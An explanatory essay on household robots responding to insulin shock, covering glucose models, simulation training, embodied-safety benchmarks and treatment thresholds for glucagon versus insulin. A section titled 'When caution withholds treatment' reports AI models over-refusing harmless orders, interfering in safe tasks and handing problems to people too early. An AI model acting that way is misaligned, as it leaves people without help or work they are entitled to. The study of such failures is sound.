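The first equation gives the change in glucose per minute. Glucose drifts towards its baseline at rate p₁, falls in proportion to both insulin's action and the glucose present, and rises with food. The second equation delays insulin's effect, since extra insulin in the blood must build up X before it lowers glucose. The third describes insulin entering and leaving the blood.

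Bergman and Cobelli left out glucagon. *Modelling the effects of glucagon during glucose tolerance testing* (Kelly, Fitches and colleagues, 2019) includes it in two ways. The simpler version adds δ(E − E_b) to the first equation, where E is the glucagon in the blood, E_b is its baseline and δ is the strength of its effect on glucose.

### What the model predicts for a falling reading

A woman with the values in the table might have a blood glucose of 70 mg/dL while an earlier injection holds her blood insulin at 21 μU/mL, three times the baseline. If her insulin has stayed at that level long enough for X to settle, then X = (p₃/p₂)(21 − 7), or about 0.0148 per minute. Her glucose is then falling by 0.0148 × 70, or about 1 mg/dL a minute.

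The table below compares four possible actions, using round numbers for illustration. In this example, 15 grams of sugar enter the blood evenly over an hour and spread through 12 litres of fluid, which makes D about 2.1 mg/dL a minute. Glucagon adds 3 mg/dL a minute from the start, and another dose of insulin immediately raises the excess insulin in her blood from 14 to 42 μU/mL.

| Action at 70 mg/dL | Glucose after 15 minutes | Glucose after 30 minutes |
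|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 45 |
| Sugar by mouth | 84 | 95 |
| Glucagon | 96 | 118 |
| More insulin | 54 | 38 |

The insulin row shows that giving insulin, the worst possible action, leaves glucose only 2 mg/dL lower after 15 minutes than doing nothing. That difference is far too small for a glucose sensor to detect reliably, and it grows only later, once the extra insulin has raised X. A robot that judged its actions by the next reading could miss the mistake, but it can use the equations to predict the harm before anyone gives the dose.

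They also show why one glass of juice may not be enough. If her insulin stays at the same level, her glucose rises to about 112 after an hour, when the sugar runs out, then falls back to 70 about half an hour later. A robot that returned to its charger after one good reading would miss this second low.

All these predictions depend on values that the robot doesn't know precisely. Zahedifar and Keymasi Khalaji set p₁ to zero, so their patient's glucose never recovers unaided. *Lipid Composition of Cell Membranes and Its Relevance in Type 2 Diabetes* gives a human average for p₁ of 0.021 per minute in its account of Bergman's model. If only p₁ changed to that value, the untreated woman's glucose would be 59 after half an hour instead of 45, and would level off near 53. A robot should therefore run the model with a range of plausible values and prepare for the lower predictions.

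The equations are also incomplete. Kelly and colleagues' glucagon term does not account for the sugar stored in the liver, so it predicts the same benefit after a two-day fast as after dinner. A long fast may leave little sugar for the drug to release. An engineer could add a variable for the remaining sugar and make δ decrease with it, but the robot would still have to guess when the woman last ate.

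Researchers can measure glucagon's effect without waiting for an emergency. *Mini-Dose Glucagon for Mild and Moderate Hypoglycemia in Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial that gave 12 adults three small glucagon doses on different days, in random order. Each day they received the dose twice, the second time after an insulin injection meant to lower their glucose. A dose of 75 micrograms had too little effect, while 150 micrograms worked well without causing nausea. The usual rescue injection is nearly seven times as large as the 150-microgram dose, so these results could help calibrate a model but would not show how an unconscious person responds to a full dose.

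Injected insulin adds a further complication, because it enters the blood gradually from under the skin. *Evaluating Deep Q-Learning Algorithms for Controlling Blood Glucose* points out that the minimal model omits this delay and the delay in glucose measurement, while two larger models include both. The second delay is easy to add. In *Unannounced Meals in the Artificial Pancreas*, a single equation links glucose under the skin, G_s, to glucose in the blood. If the two agree when nothing is changing, it becomes:

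dG_s/dt = (G − G_s)/τ, and therefore G = G_s + τ · dG_s/dt

Here τ is the lag. In the first section's example, where the lag was ten minutes, the robot could use the equation to correct the displayed 70 mg/dL to 50. The correction also magnifies errors. With that lag, misjudging the slope by 0.5 mg/dL a minute would shift the estimate by 5 mg/dL.

Given these uncertainties, the robot shouldn't use the model to calculate doses, and it doesn't need to, since the protocol specifies them. The model is more useful for deciding when to check again and for noticing when a person isn't responding as expected.

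### Why an accurate forecast can still be wrong about insulin

A company might train a neural network on years of sensor readings instead of using equations. Such networks forecast glucose well, but using their forecasts to choose a treatment causes problems.

Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two networks on six weeks of data from one person with type 1 diabetes. Their typical errors when predicting glucose half an hour ahead were nearly identical, at 21.4 and 21.7 mg/dL, but the slightly more accurate network had wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose. People inject more insulin for bigger meals, so in the data a large dose usually comes just before a rise. The other network first passed food and insulin through a fixed layer based on physiology, and it correctly learned that food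 raises glucose and insulin lowers it.

The researchers then replayed five after-meal periods on a computer, using each network to advise on extra insulin. The network with the error never recommended any. With the other network's advice, the share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 81%. With only one person and five meals, the study can't show how common the error is, but it shows that a standard accuracy test can miss it.

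Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, found a similar problem in ten simulated adults. Their network's typical error half an hour ahead was 11.6 mg/dL, compared with 18.5 for Loop, a program with separate built-in rules for food and insulin. But Loop did better when the two were used to choose mealtime doses. The virtual patients spent 86% of their time in the target range with Loop and 77% with the network, which also caused more low blood sugar. The network's error four hours ahead was 23 mg/dL for familiar pairings of food and insulin and 63 for unfamiliar ones, while Loop's error was nearly the same for both.

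A network trained on ordinary days has little basis for predicting the result of a rescue, because the person takes sugar without the insulin that would accompany a meal. When Lee and colleagues tested their network with food or insulin alone, it tended to underestimate the effect or even predict the opposite one.

Statisticians write this distinction as P(glucose | insulin) and P(glucose | do(insulin)). The first describes the glucose levels of people who happened to take insulin, and the second describes what would happen if somebody gave it. Choosing a treatment requires the second. *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (Gupta, Gong and colleagues, 2024) argues that robots need this kind of knowledge to act in the physical world, and that a predictive model can acquire it if its training data include deliberate interventions. Lee and colleagues expect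 learned forecasters to beat rule-based ones once engineers train them to separate the two effects.

A robot can already use causal predictions for simpler tasks, such as stacking blocks. In *COBRA-PPM*, Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues (2024) gave a robot a causal model that ran a physics simulation of placing the next block at each possible spot on a tower. The robot chose the spot where the tower was most likely to stand, allowing for errors in its vision and grip. It succeeded 94.2% of the time in simulation, and they also demonstrated the method on a real domestic robot. The method still failed about one time in 17, even though the physics of rigid blocks is much better understood than the physiology of a particular patient.

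### How pumps learned from virtual patients

Nobody can ethically give unconscious people random treatments to collect data on the effects, but engineers can test such treatments on simulated patients. The makers of automated insulin pumps have used simulated patients for almost two decades. These pumps combine a glucose sensor, a control program and a device that delivers insulin, and they adjust the dose while their owners sleep.

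Their main tool is the UVA/Padova simulator, named after the universities of Virginia and Padua. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists its four parts as a virtual patient, a sensor with realistic errors, a controller and a pump. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the simulator's designers created 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children by drawing each one's parameters from distributions that describe real people with type 1 diabetes. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator in place of animal trials for testing the control programs of automated pumps. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* notes that the agency has since accepted it for certain tests of new insulins and glucose sensors.

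*Diabetes Technology* reports that the simulator runs a full day of automated control in under two seconds. At that speed, it could simulate 2,400 half-hour emergencies, a year's worth for the imagined fleet of ten thousand homes, in less than two minutes. Trial and error is also harmless when the patients are virtual. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, for example, applied reinforcement learning to insulin dosing in 20 virtual patients.

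Many pumps stop delivering insulin when they predict a low, because glucose can keep falling after the insulin stops. In the minimal model, if all the extra insulin vanished from the imaginary woman's blood the moment her glucose reached 70 mg/dL, her glucose would still fall to 49 within half an hour, because X takes about 50 minutes to halve. One commercial system draws a straight line through the last four readings and stops the insulin if the line reaches 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes. Readings of 110, 105, 100 and 95 at five-minute intervals put the line at 65 mg/dL after 30 minutes, so the pump would stop the insulin.

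In the PROLOG trial of this system, published in 2018, 103 people spent three weeks with the feature and three weeks without it. Their glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 2.6% of the time with it and 3.2% without, a difference of about nine minutes a day. A six-month American trial with 168 participants, published in 2019, tested a fuller system that also increases insulin when glucose is high. Time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the group with the system and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Neither group had a severe low, so the trial could not show whether the system prevents insulin shock.

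The regulator accepted simulator tests in place of animal tests but still required trials in people. *Diabetes Technology* explains that success in simulation doesn't guarantee success in patients. Simulation helps engineers test extreme situations and discard bad designs early.

A pump also has a much easier task than a household robot. It measures one quantity, controls one or two drugs, and does not have to find the patient. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez observe that careful design has worked best in projects such as space missions, where the inputs are fairly simple and the programmers understand the possible environments in detail. A pump fits that description better than a robot in a cluttered bedroom does.

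### Practice in simulated homes

For a robot, the simulator would need a home as well as a body. Engineers could train a policy in four steps:

1. Draw a home at random, with its floor plan, lighting and clutter, and choose where the person is lying and where the glucagon is.
2. Draw a body at random, including its insulin sensitivity, the insulin still active and the sensor's lag.
3. Let the robot act until the person recovers or time runs out, and score the result.
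4. Adjust the policy to favour the actions that scored well, and start again with a new home and body.

Roboticists call this domain randomisation. No simulated bedroom matches the owner's, but a policy that works in thousands of different simulated ones is more likely to work in hers. This kind of practice suits physical skills best. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez acknowledge that learned policies substantially outperform heavily engineered ones at walking and at delicate handling, which would include gripping a small spray.

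Transfer from simulation to reality fails when the real world differs in a way that nobody thought to vary in the simulation. The pump simulator had such a gap. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in the simulator's 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, although people's sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. More virtual patients would not have helped, because none of them had this daily variation, which the 2017 version added.

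Learning can make such errors worse, because the algorithm reinforces any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, even if it works only there. If the simulated spray always releases its dose when the gripper closes, the robot may learn to squeeze without checking that the nozzle is in the nostril. Blankets, limp arms and soft skin are also harder to simulate than plates and tables.

The largest gap in simulating insulin shock is how glucose affects behaviour. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes a version of the pump simulator in which the user sets the virtual patients' meals as amounts of carbohydrate. This is reasonable for testing a pump, but it leaves out the person who chokes or pushes a drink away. A household robot would have to practise on those cases, so its simulator would need rules for when falling glucose makes a particular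 person confused and when it makes swallowing unsafe. Doctors can't reliably predict the glucose levels at which these happen, so engineers would have to vary them widely and accept a more cautious policy.

Work on simulated emergencies for care robots is at an early stage. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton propose that a robot could simulate high-risk situations, such as a patient who becomes unresponsive, to work out what the patient needs. In their own pilot study, 11 older adults and 9 care partners interacted with a Pepper robot trained for conversation and emotional support.

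### When a good average hides an emergency

Even a perfect simulator could produce a dangerous robot if the engineers maximised the wrong average. In the French cohort, severe episodes occurred about 0.24 times per person per year, or roughly once every 1,500 days. Suppose a robot earns up to 1 point a day. One policy never interrupts the housework. It earns 0.91 on ordinary days and 0 on the day of an emergency, when it lets the owner die. A second policy stops regularly to check on the owner, and earns 0.90 on ordinary days and 1 on the day of an emergency. The first policy has the higher average, 0.909 against 0.900.

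Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's formula allows for this, because engineers can give a death any value in V. The mistake in the example was to score a death as one bad day. The second policy scores higher once a failed emergency loses more than about 14 points, equal to two weeks of perfect housework, and any sensible penalty for a death is far larger.

Even with a correct V, training is difficult because emergencies are rare. If the simulator drew them at their real rate, 10,000 simulated days would contain only about seven. Engineers can instead make half of the simulated days emergencies and then weight the average, counting each emergency day as 1/750 of a day and each ordinary day as about two days. Without that correction, the robot would learn that a person lying on a sofa is as likely as not to be in a coma, and it would keep waking its owner from naps.

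Another approach is to judge a policy by its worst world instead of its average. Engineers can measure how far each policy falls short of the best achievable result in each world, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. This works better than choosing π to maximise the smallest V(π, w), because in some worlds the glucagon is missing, the phone is dead and nobody is near. Every policy fails in those worlds, so all policies would tie on their worst score. Their shortfall there is zero, however, so measuring shortfall keeps those worlds from affecting the choice.

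A simpler rule, which may suit a household robot better, is to require a minimum success rate in each type of emergency on a list and choose the policy with the best average among those that pass. Excellent results with patients in bed could not then make up for failures with patients on the bathroom floor. Someone still has to write the list, and an emergency left off it has no influence on the policy under any of these methods.

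## What foundation models know about emergencies

Companies train foundation models on vast amounts of text, images or video, then use them for many tasks, including planning for robots. The text includes first-aid manuals, so a robot run by such a model could describe the treatment for insulin shock without having treated anyone. How far this knowledge can replace experience depends on how well the robot can state the right response, recognise an emergency nobody has pointed out, put the steps in order and carry them out. Current models are good at stating the response but much less reliable at noticing that someone needs one.

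### Stating the right response

Early chatbots gave poor first-aid advice. *Applications of large language models in cardiovascular disease*, a systematic review, describes a test in which researchers asked Microsoft's Bing Chat what to do about a heart attack. The answers followed the guidelines 7.3% of the time in India, 8.6% in the Gambia and 16.8% in the United States. Some advised opening the windows, and many did not mention calling an ambulance or starting resuscitation.

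Later models did far better. West, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet written descriptions of a drowning, an animal bite, an opioid overdose, a lightning strike and frostbite. They presented each description three times and marked the answers from 0 (wrong or unsafe) to 2 (entirely correct). Both models got full marks for identifying the problem and judging its urgency. For the first-aid advice itself, Claude averaged 2.0 and GPT-4o 1.5. Both lost more marks for incomplete answers than for unsafe ones, but an omission can also be dangerous, for example if instructions for insulin shock left out checking whether the person can swallow.

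Triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care, is a harder test. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (2025), ChatGPT and Gemini recommended hospital for all five emergency cases, including a stroke and sepsis. The British health service's rule-based symptom checker missed one, a sudden rise in eye pressure, for which it recommended a call with a nurse.

The most worrying result is that ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool OpenAI launched in January 2026, underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies in a February study. The study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 different conditions. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

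That figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. The main test covered only two, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, with two versions of each. Testing each version under 16 conditions gave 64 responses. The tool underestimated the urgency in 33 of them, including 28 of the 32 about asthma but only 5 of the 32 (16%) about ketoacidosis. It never underestimated the urgency in a further 128 responses about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta.

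Diabetic ketoacidosis is a build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin, usually with very high blood sugar, so it is almost the opposite of insulin shock. The way ChatGPT Health failed on it is still relevant to both conditions. The tool identified early ketoacidosis correctly but recommended care outside hospital, although ketoacidosis is always an emergency. In the asthma cases, it mentioned a warning sign in the patient's carbon dioxide level but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* suggests that the model recognises classic cases but fails when the urgency depends on how the illness is progressing.

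The danger of insulin shock often depends on how fast it progresses. A woman who is still talking at 58 mg/dL could be unconscious 15 minutes later if her glucose is falling quickly. A robot that was reassured by her speech would make the same mistake as in the asthma case.

None of these studies included insulin shock. Other studies have tested chatbots on diabetes. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* compares three chatbots' advice with guidelines on taking diabetes drugs during the fast, and *Comparative Performance of ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5* tests two models on a specialist diabetology exam. A good score on either would be weak evidence that a model could help someone found confused at night.

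### One scene, tested three ways

Suppose a 74-year-old man with type 1 diabetes injects his insulin before lunch, then gets distracted and doesn't eat. Half an hour later he is sitting at the kitchen table, sweating and pushing a fork around his plate, while the robot unloads the dishwasher. His blood glucose is 46 mg/dL. A researcher could turn this scene into three tests.

| Version | What the model receives | What it has to work out |
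|---|---|---|
| Question | "My father uses insulin. He is confused, his meter reads 46, and he can swallow. What should I do?" | The treatment |
| Video | A 30-second clip of him at the table, and the question "Does anyone here need help?" | That he is ill, the likely cause and the treatment |
| Unannounced event | An order to unload the dishwasher, and the usual camera and microphone feed | That something is wrong, that it matters more than the dishes, what to check, what to do and when |

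The person who wrote the question has already picked out the facts that matter, so a model can answer it by recalling text from a leaflet. With the video, the model has to find those facts itself, but the researcher still prompts it to look for trouble at the right moment. A model that answered "yes" to every clip would pass unless the researcher also included clips with no emergency, such as a healthy man daydreaming over his lunch.

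In the unannounced version, the robot has to interrupt its own task without being asked. If it finishes the top rack first, the man could wait several more minutes for help. The robot may also have seen him inject his insulin and then not eat, which the clip doesn't show. A fair test would measure whether the robot connects those two events half an hour later.

### Recognising danger without being told

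Researchers have built several benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the safety of household robots. An early one, SafeAgentBench (2024), tests whether a robot's planner refuses dangerous orders. In *MADRA*, Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2026) used it and their own benchmark and found that ordinary planners running on GPT-4 rejected fewer than 10% of dangerous orders. In a medical emergency, though, the order may be harmless, such as unloading the dishwasher, while the danger comes from something else in the room.

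*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. It placed 388 hazards, such as a bottle of oil on the stove, in 161 simulated scenarios of ordinary household tasks. The model used camera images to choose each action from a list of 18. With only a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, but just 33.8% safely. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 42.5% safely.

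The researchers then gave the models the exact safety conditions to meet. GPT-4o's rate of safe completions doubled to 67.5%, and it dealt with 91.2% of the hazards that came up. Evidently it could handle most hazards but often failed to detect them. Part of the trouble was visual. When Lu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to list the risks before it started, it named 47.8% from the images alone and 65.7% when boxes marked the objects.

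Even the hardest version of this test included a reminder about hazards, which the robot in the kitchen wouldn't get. The simulator also leaves out what the people in the home are doing, so nobody in it can fall ill during a chore.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested when models warn of danger, using 438 videos of robots doing something dangerous, made with simulation and video generation. People marked when the danger first became visible and the last moment when intervening would still help. GPT-5.1 raised an alarm in 75% of the videos, but the alarm came in the best window in only 14% of all videos and before the danger began in 38%. Claude Opus 4.1 raised an alarm in 94%, with 15% in the best window and 67% too early. Every video contains a hazard, so a model that always raised an alarm would detect 100%, which makes the timing more informative than the total. Pu and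 colleagues note that Choi, Lee and Song (2025) had described a similar overreaction to images of emergencies.

Pu and colleagues also built a monitor from two models. A fast one screens the video and passes doubtful moments to a slower one that reasons about them. The average delay was 3.1 seconds, which matters little in insulin shock, though it would matter if a knife were about to fall. The slower model's memory would be a bigger problem in the kitchen, where the vital clue is half an hour old. That model receives only the last two frames, and in one case the monitor missed a hazard because the vital clue was in an earlier one.

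*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images, all taken from generated video. In each task, the model must name the danger, choose a type of response, and propose a workable next action. In the single-image tasks, it can carry on, refuse, ask a question, or continue with precautions. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure or hand over to a person. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting all three parts right in 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%.

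These scores may overstate how well the models notice danger. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% on single images with all the information, and still scored 32.3% when the researchers removed the image and left only the text, so the wording of a task can reveal much of the answer. An order to unload the dishwasher gives no such hint that a man at the table is ill. On the sequences, the same model's score fell from 57.4% to 43.1% without the earlier images.

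The table shows how far these benchmarks are from testing a medical emergency.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Medical emergency |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | Refusing dangerous orders | No |
| IS-Bench | Avoiding hazards during simulated chores | No |
| HomeSafe-Bench | Spotting a robot's own dangerous actions in video | No |
| EmbodiSafety | Choosing a response to a dangerous order, hazard or failed attempt | None described |

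These tests measure a related skill, whether a model detects a danger that nobody mentioned, such as a misplaced bottle of oil. A model could get full marks on all of them and still fail to recognize a man in insulin shock, because a confused person looks nothing like a misplaced bottle.

### Putting the steps in order

Correct actions can be fatal in the wrong order. A robot that gives a drowsy man juice before checking whether he can swallow has completed both steps, and a test based only on his final glucose reading could count this as a success.

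Lu and colleagues designed their scoring to catch such errors. For each hazard, they specified whether the model had to deal with it before or after a risky action. For instance, a model has to wipe a dirty plate before putting an apple on it, and turn off a stove after using it. GPT-4o met 81.5% of the conditions that came after a risky action, but only 16.7% of those that came before one. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 90.5% and 30.3%, respectively. In insulin shock, the swallowing check comes before the risky action and the second glucose reading comes after it, so these models were weaker at the kind of step that prevents choking.

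Lu and colleagues think that models can often infer the later steps from the list of actions already taken, whereas the earlier steps depend more on looking closely at the scene. Their other results fit this explanation. When the researchers spelled out the conditions, GPT-4o met 94.1% of those that came before a risky action, and Gemini 2.5 Pro met all of them. The models could order the steps once told what to watch for, so a written protocol should help a robot a great deal after it has recognised the emergency.

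Asking a model to work out the dangers is less effective. Telling the models to list the risks before planning raised the share of hazards they dealt with by 9.3 percentage points on average, but lowered the share of tasks they completed by 9.4 points. GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%. This matters in a rescue because the unfinished task could be the treatment.

### Carrying the steps out

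A model that plans a rescue correctly still needs a body that can perform it. In IS-Bench, the model issues a command such as "place on top" and the simulator carries it out. EmbodiSafety doesn't involve a moving robot either, and even so, models often failed at proposing the right action. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response 72.6% of the time. It identified the danger in 95.8% of those cases, and proposed suitable handling in 80.7% of the cases where it got both right. Multiplying the three gives its overall score of 56.1%. If a robot successfully carried out 90% of those plans, the score would fall to about 50%.

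Some of the errors were physical. In one task, a robot left a glass beaker tilted against the edge of a metal holder. A small model that Cui and colleagues had trained was right to retry, but it skipped lifting the beaker clear first. Pressing the plunger of a nasal spray too early would be a similar error.

Reading about glucagon doesn't teach a robot how hard to press a plunger or how to reach the face of someone lying on her stomach. Practice on a dummy could teach it the hand movements, but a dummy is easier to approach than a person having a seizure. Experience with medical robots may not carry over well to a robot alone with an unconscious person. *Towards Next-Generation Healthcare* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists surgery, rehabilitation and mobile support in clinics among the main uses of medical robots, and in most of those settings trained staff are nearby to take over.

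### When caution withholds treatment

Besides missing a problem or acting carelessly, a model can refuse to act when it should. Its maker may train it to avoid giving medical advice, for fear of harm or lawsuits. In a chat window this does little harm, since the user can ask someone else. But a robot that refused to "administer medication" to an unconscious woman would leave her without the glucagon she needs.

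The available evidence on excessive refusal comes from household orders, not rescues. Wang and colleagues wrote 400 dangerous orders, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave, and 400 harmless ones that resemble them, such as putting a ceramic bowl in. A GPT-4 planner that had to reason about safety first rejected 85% of the dangerous orders but carried out only 32% of the safe ones. Ordinary planners carried out between 48% and 68% of the safe ones.

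When a woman with diabetes is unconscious from insulin shock, insulin could kill her and glucagon could save her. "Give her the insulin" and "Give her the glucagon" are both orders to put a hormone into her body, so a model trained to avoid the whole subject would refuse both.

To reduce needless refusals, Wang and colleagues have several copies of a model debate whether an order is safe, while another copy scores their arguments and gives lower scores to those based on imaginary dangers. They report that the method rejects over 90% of dangerous orders and still accepts many harmless ones. But a debate takes time, so engineers would do better to decide how the robot should handle glucagon before it enters the home.

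The newest models are also overcautious. In EmbodiSafety, Claude Opus 5.5 interfered in 49% of the single-image tasks where it could safely have carried on, and in 42% of such sequences. GPT-6 Astra did so in 42% and 26%. These were mostly clear errors. When Cui and colleagues had three other experts label a sample of tasks, the experts rarely accepted any alternative to carrying on. Chatbots can be overcautious about health too. The cardiovascular review found that ChatGPT's exercise plans recommended medical clearance even for people at low risk.

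Handing over to a person too early can also delay treatment. In 22.2% of the failures that a robot could have fixed itself, Claude Opus 5.5 handed the problem to a person. If the man in the kitchen can still swallow, he needs juice now, and a relative 20 minutes away can't give it to him.

Training can make this worse. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples of safe behaviour. Afterwards it no longer tried to fix problems that needed a person, but it also handed over 55.6% of the problems it could have fixed, up from 7.1% before training.

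EmbodiSafety also expects a robot to stop once it hands a problem to a person, which suits broken equipment better than a medical emergency. In one of its tasks, a robot can't open a locked steriliser, and the correct answer is to stop, leave the machine on standby and notify a technician. When someone is unconscious from insulin shock, the robot has to call for help and give glucagon in the same minute. A model trained only on examples like the steriliser might make the call and then wait. I think any benchmark for emergencies needs a seventh response, calling a person and continuing to help.

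### Are newer models closing the gap?

Newer models should do better than those tested in IS-Bench, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of safe completions in IS-Bench but came last of the six commercial models in EmbodiSafety. It scored 40.8% on single images and 37.0% on sequences, compared with 56.1% and 61.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. The best models have also become good at recognising when to hand over to a person. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 48 of the 53 sequences that required it. Qwen3.5-35B, a model that anyone can download, tried to solve the problem itself in 85% of them.

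Triage may have improved too. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. ChatGPT-5.5 overestimated the urgency in only 5.3% of all its responses, so it didn't achieve its result by sending everyone to hospital. In an earlier study, ChatGPT Health had failed in 28 of its 32 responses about asthma, but the two studies used different cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

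Developers could also train models specifically for emergencies. Training on the 40,000 examples raised the small model's score on single images from 37.3% to 52.2%, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's. Cui and colleagues generated videos of rare hazards because staging them would have been dangerous, and developers could do the same for medical emergencies, such as a man slumping over his lunch. They would also need many videos of harmless lookalikes, such as naps, or the model would learn to call ambulances for people who don't need them.

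But newer models showed no clear improvement on the EmbodiSafety sequences. GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%, while its successors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.4% and 57.2%. With 540 tasks, differences that small could be due to chance. The scoring was also lenient, requiring a model to mention only half of the precautions on the reference list. In insulin shock, a forgotten precaution could be checking whether the person can swallow.

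Until models can reliably notice trouble, engineers can use a glucose sensor to alert the robot. When the man's glucose falls below the alarm level, the sensor's message prompts the robot to stop unloading the dishwasher and ask him to lift a hand. The message gives the model something close to a written question about an emergency, which foundation models handle well, although the robot still has to judge the man's condition and hand him the juice. A stroke doesn't set off a glucose alarm, so the robot would have to notice the drooping face or slurred speech itself.

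## Acting before the cause is known

Suppose a robot finds a man with type 1 diabetes slumped in his armchair. His glucose sensor fell off that morning, so the robot has no reading. He doesn't answer to his name or stir when the robot touches his shoulder. Low blood sugar is a likely cause, but a stroke, very high blood sugar, alcohol or a head injury could look the same. He may need help before anyone knows the cause.

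Doctors often have to treat people without being sure what is wrong with them. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* credits two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, with bringing a method for this into medicine in 1975. They asked how probable a disease has to be before treating it is better than not treating it, a probability called the treatment threshold.

### Deriving the treatment threshold

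Let p be the probability that the man has low blood sugar. Let B be the benefit of treatment if he has it, and C the harm of treatment if he doesn't. Compared with doing nothing, treatment gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it gains:

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

p > C/(B + C)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/C) in *The threshold model revisited*. This form shows that only the ratio of B to C matters, so an engineer has to say only how many times larger the benefit is than the harm, not what a life is worth in points.

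Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the definition of the disease and again in the benefit of treating it. This mistake is easy to make with insulin shock, because its definition includes needing help. Here p is the probability that the man's blood sugar is low enough to explain his state, and B covers the harms that treatment could prevent, such as brain damage or death.

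### The same doubt, two drugs

The robot might consider giving glucagon in case his blood sugar is low, or insulin in case it is very high. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Drug | Condition it treats | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucagon | Low blood sugar | 100 | 2 | 2/102, or about 2% |
| Insulin | Very high blood sugar | 5 | 100 | 100/105, or about 95% |

Glucagon can save the life of someone with low blood sugar, and it does little harm to anyone else. *Glucagon as a Therapeutic Approach to Severe Hypoglycemia* (Porcellati, Di Mauro and colleagues, 2021) reports that studies of the nasal spray found nausea, headache, vomiting and a blocked nose, but no major side effects. Insulin could kill someone whose blood sugar is low, and giving it at home helps little even when blood sugar is very high. RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, advises treating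 very high blood sugar in hospital wherever possible, because these patients also need fluids and close monitoring.

Suppose the robot estimates a 40% chance that the man has low blood sugar and a 10% chance that he has very high blood sugar. Giving glucagon gains an average of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 2, or 38.8 points, while giving insulin loses an average of 89.5. The robot should therefore give him glucagon and withhold insulin, even though it is equally unsure what is wrong with him in both calculations.

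First-aid organisations give similar advice. In *Diabetic Emergencies*, the Red Cross advises helpers to give sugar if they can't tell whether the person's blood sugar is low or high. Sugar could save the person's life if it is low and would do no major harm if it is high. St John WA, in Western Australia, gives the same advice about sugar, but tells helpers to assist with medication for high blood sugar only if the person asks.

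That advice assumes the person can swallow. For someone awake, juice might have a B of 100 and a C of 1, which puts the threshold at 1%. For someone drowsy, suppose the risk of choking lowers the outcome by 40 points on average, whatever his blood sugar. B then falls to 60 and C rises to 41, which raises the threshold to 41%. Glucagon treats the same condition with a threshold of 2%, so the robot has no reason to risk giving him juice.

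Ambulance crews used to give unconscious patients a "coma cocktail", a mixture of drugs for several possible causes. It could include sugar, naloxone for opioid overdose, flumazenil for overdoses of sedatives such as Valium, and a vitamin. *Altered Mental Status* (Sanello, Gausche-Hill and colleagues, 2018) reports that crews have largely abandoned it because the drugs carry risks. But *No more coma cocktails* (2002), which condemns the practice, still advises giving sugar whenever it is unclear whether the patient's blood sugar is low.

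*Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning* strongly recommends naloxone, one of the two antidotes in the cocktail, for a comatose patient with a suspected opioid overdose. It recommends flumazenil, the other antidote, less strongly, and rules it out for people who have epilepsy or have also taken something that promotes seizures. A robot should therefore have a separate threshold for each drug rather than a single setting for how cautious it is.

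### When a check is worth its delay

A finger-prick test would show whether the man's blood sugar is low, but it takes time. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extends the method to tests by using two thresholds. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worth doing only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

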